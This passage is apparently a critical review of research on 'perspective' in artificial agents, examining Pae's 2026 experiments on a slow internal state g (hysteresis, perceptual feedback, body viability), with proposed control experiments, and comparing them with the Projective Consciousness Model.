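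The model does better on the condition that a system must be able to treat its view as one among several, because its agents calculate how things would look from wherever each move would take them. The virtual humans in *Combining the Projective Consciousness Model and Virtual Humans to assess ToM capacity* (2021) also simulate how the world appears to other characters, and they infer what those characters want from their expressions and orientation. As with the robots that described a rolling ball, the designers programmed this conversion between viewpoints. Rudrauf and colleagues acknowledge that some of their simulations have needed ad hoc solutions and that they haven't yet unified the model's parts.

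### Perspective as a stance

When two people look at a half-full glass from the same place, one may see enough water and the other too little. *Minimal Computational Preconditions for Subjective Perspective in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) uses "perspective" for this kind of difference. The idea comes from phenomenology, the philosophical study of the structure of experience. For example, an anxious person sees the whole room as threatening from the start, rather than seeing a neutral room and then judging it to be threatening. On this account, a perspective affects everything the subject encounters, usually goes unnoticed, changes how the subject uses information, and persists over time.

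Pae's agent has two internal states. The fast one, z, follows what the agent senses from step to step. The slow one, g, is a set of twelve numbers that represents the perspective. The policy uses both. The agent receives no reward. It learns to predict its next observation, and its policy learns to prefer actions with predictable results. The policy's training signal can't change g, so g isn't learned as a means of choosing actions.

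The agent moves around a grid with three zones that differ only in the noise in its observations, which is 0.6 in the first, 0.3 in the second and 0.05 in the third. Pae trained five copies for 48,000 steps each, from different random starting points. By the end, they spent nearly all their time in the least noisy zone.

Pae then tested how the agents responded to changes in noise. After 150 steps under the original conditions, the two outer zones, the quietest and the noisiest, swapped noise levels every 40 steps. Pae also tried swaps every 20 and every 80 steps. Pae reduced g to a single score, its position along the line between its average values under the two arrangements. The score changed gradually after each swap and followed a different path depending on the direction of the swap. The randomness of the policy's choices fluctuated quickly and differed little between the two directions.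 Pae calls the direction-dependent lag *hysteresis* and argues that it is a measurable signature of "perspective-like subjectivity".

### How much of the lag was built in

At each step, the agent updates g by mixing its old value with a new proposal, h, from the network:

g_new = (1 − d) g_old + d h

The damping constant d determines how far g moves toward the proposal at each step. If d is 0.05 and h jumps from 0 to 1, g reaches 0.40 after ten steps, 0.64 after twenty and 0.87 after forty. The formula itself makes g lag behind what the network has learned. Training also penalised the agent for rapid changes in g. Pae says the first three features of a perspective are part of the design and only persistence needs testing, but the damping and the penalty build in much of the persistence as well.

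The way Pae scored g guarantees some of the difference between swap directions. The score measures g's position along the line between its averages under the two arrangements, so the average score must differ between them, and the score will tend to rise after one swap and fall after the other. The policy's randomness doesn't have to follow this pattern, because a policy can be equally random under both arrangements. A fairer comparison would score the fast state z along its own corresponding line.

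Pae describes differently shaped paths for the rise and the fall, whereas damping alone would make them mirror images. The asymmetry could come from what the network learned, or from where the agent was when the noise changed. For example, an agent that leaves its favourite zone when that zone becomes noisy may be elsewhere when the noise swaps back.

But simple physical systems also respond differently depending on the direction of change. A kettle boils in a few minutes but takes much longer to cool, and this lag disappears if we wait. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 has a more lasting memory. At 20 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last cold or warm, and it stays that way for as long as the temperature stays at 20. To find out which of them g resembles, we could keep the agent in one place and leave the noise unchanged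 until g stops changing. If g settled at the same value whichever arrangement came before, the agent would have shown only a lag.

Pae could answer that a kettle's temperature doesn't affect how anything appears to the kettle, while g influences the rest of the agent. That difference is relevant, but it makes the influence of g more important than its lag, and this experiment didn't measure that influence. Pae suggests measuring it by changing g directly while keeping everything else fixed. Training the agent without the damping or the penalty would also help. If g still became slow and kept a trace of the past, the agent would have developed a persistent state that its designer hadn't imposed.

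### Feedback into perception

*Same World, Differently Given* (Pae, 2026) lets g affect what the agent perceives. The network turns each observation into sixteen numbers, and g now determines how much to amplify or reduce each one. The agent also adjusts how quickly g changes, with an update rate between 0.03 and 0.30.

Pae put the new agent on a larger grid. The main experiment, which Pae ran 30 times, had 50 normal episodes, 50 with brief distortions of the agent's observations, and 50 more normal ones. To isolate the effect of g, Pae gave the network the same 25 observations with different values of g. Using the g from the final episodes instead of zero rotated the main direction of variation in the network's responses by a median of 25.5 degrees. Amplifying all sixteen numbers equally would not have rotated this direction, so g was changing their relative importance.

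This shows that the feedback works, which the first experiment did not show for g. The contribution of the agent's history is less clear. Pae reports that the amplification of five of the sixteen numbers changed in a consistent direction between the first and last blocks across the 30 runs with distortions. We would need the same comparison for undisturbed runs to separate the effect of the distortions from that of 100 more episodes of training. Pae did make such a comparison for the update rate, which fell by a median of 0.044 in the runs with distortions and 0.003 in the undisturbed runs, but this difference may be due to chance (p = 0.075).

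Pae considers the objection that any recurrent network depends on its past. Pae replies that memory in an ordinary recurrent network changes what the network does with an input, while memory in Pae's design changes how the network encodes the input. Pae also contrasts g with a *belief state*, an agent's best estimate of its current situation. Two ideal estimators with the same estimate should behave alike, however they reached it, so a lasting trace of the past would be a defect in an estimator, though Pae expects one in a perspective.

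The control experiments support a narrower claim. When Pae fixed the update rate at 0.05, the size of g kept growing, and at 0.80 it stayed fairly flat. It grew and then levelled off only with the adjustable rate. However, the adjustable rate had a median of about 0.28 in the first block, far from the rate in either control, so g might also have levelled off with the rate fixed at 0.28.

If history-dependent encoding were enough for a perspective, a security camera with automatic exposure would have a simple one. It has a slow internal state that changes how it registers new light, so it encodes the same scene differently depending on what came before. If someone switches off a bright light, for example, the picture is too dark until the camera adjusts. Pae's agent has a richer version of this, since it learned which numbers to amplify and can change its own rate of adjustment. Pae describes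 the measurements as computational analogs and doesn't claim that the agent has a perspective in the strict phenomenological sense.

The agent's movements hardly changed between the first and last blocks, with a median shift of a tenth of a cell. Pae had frozen the policy to study perception separately, so we can't tell whether the new way of encoding the world would have changed how the agent acted.

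### A body to look after

*Body-Grounded Perspective Formation and Conative Attunement in Artificial Agents* (Pae, 2026) adds a simple body. A hidden number represents the body's viability, and the agent senses it only roughly. Viability tends to rise near the top of a 15-by-15 grid and fall near the bottom, while observations become less noisy towards the right, so the top right is best in both respects.

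The agent learns to predict how each action would affect its body. A separate mechanism, which Pae calls *conation*, trains the policy to favour the actions with the best predicted effects. Pae compared the full agent with one that lacked conation and one in which errors in predicting the body couldn't reach g, using 30 runs of each:

| Agent | Time in the top-right ninth of the grid | Change in g after a bodily shock |
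|---|---|---|
| Full | 69.0% | 0.25 |
| No conation | 38.4% | 0.19 |
| No route from body to g | 70.1% | 0.04 |

An agent that moved at random would spend about 11% of its time in the top-right area. All three agents learned to predict the effects of their actions on the body, but the agent without conation had no mechanism for turning its predictions into a preference.

The last row shows that cutting the route from the body to g made no difference to how well the agent looked after its body. Conation produced this behavior without needing the perspective. Pae regards this as a useful separation between being affected by a bodily history and being disposed to act on it. It also means that the agent's care for its body is not evidence that it has a perspective.

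Pae presents the shock results as evidence that g retains a trace of what happened to the body. Pae lowered viability for 20 steps and then examined g over the next 80. But viability recovers slowly. By Pae's formula, about two thirds of the loss would remain at the end of those 80 steps if the agent did nothing to make it up. So g may have been responding to the body's still-low viability, and not only to the past shock. Restoring viability to normal immediately after the shock would separate the two explanations.

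Pae says that the agent learns without reward, because nothing scores its actions as it takes them. But the designer still decided that high viability is good and trained the policy to pursue it. The agent's body is therefore less like a bee's, whose needs affect whether the bee survives, and more like a second goal an engineer specified. Pae says the results do not show that the agent is conscious.

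### Stance and viewpoint

Pae's g and the projective model's ρ have little in common apart from the word "perspective". Pae says explicitly in the second paper that it isn't about taking another agent's viewpoint. The state g doesn't have to specify where the agent is or what lies to its left, and a system with no location at all could have a similar slow state. For instance, Pae suggests adding one to language models to track changes in the course of a conversation.

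The projective agents have a viewpoint but no stance, because they carry forward a belief about where the object is but nothing that would make the same object seem inviting after one history and threatening after another. Evidence that ρ makes an agent curious therefore doesn't support Pae's theory, and evidence that g retains a trace of the past doesn't support the projective model.

An engineer could combine them by letting a slow state like g set the value of γ. In the simulation with two objects, a higher γ made the agent stay with one object longer. If a noisy period raised γ, the agent would afterwards explore the same room more persistently, even from the same starting point and with the same sensor. Its stance would have changed its spatial perspective. We could test whether g caused the change by resetting it to its earlier value, which should restore the agent's old pattern of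 exploration.
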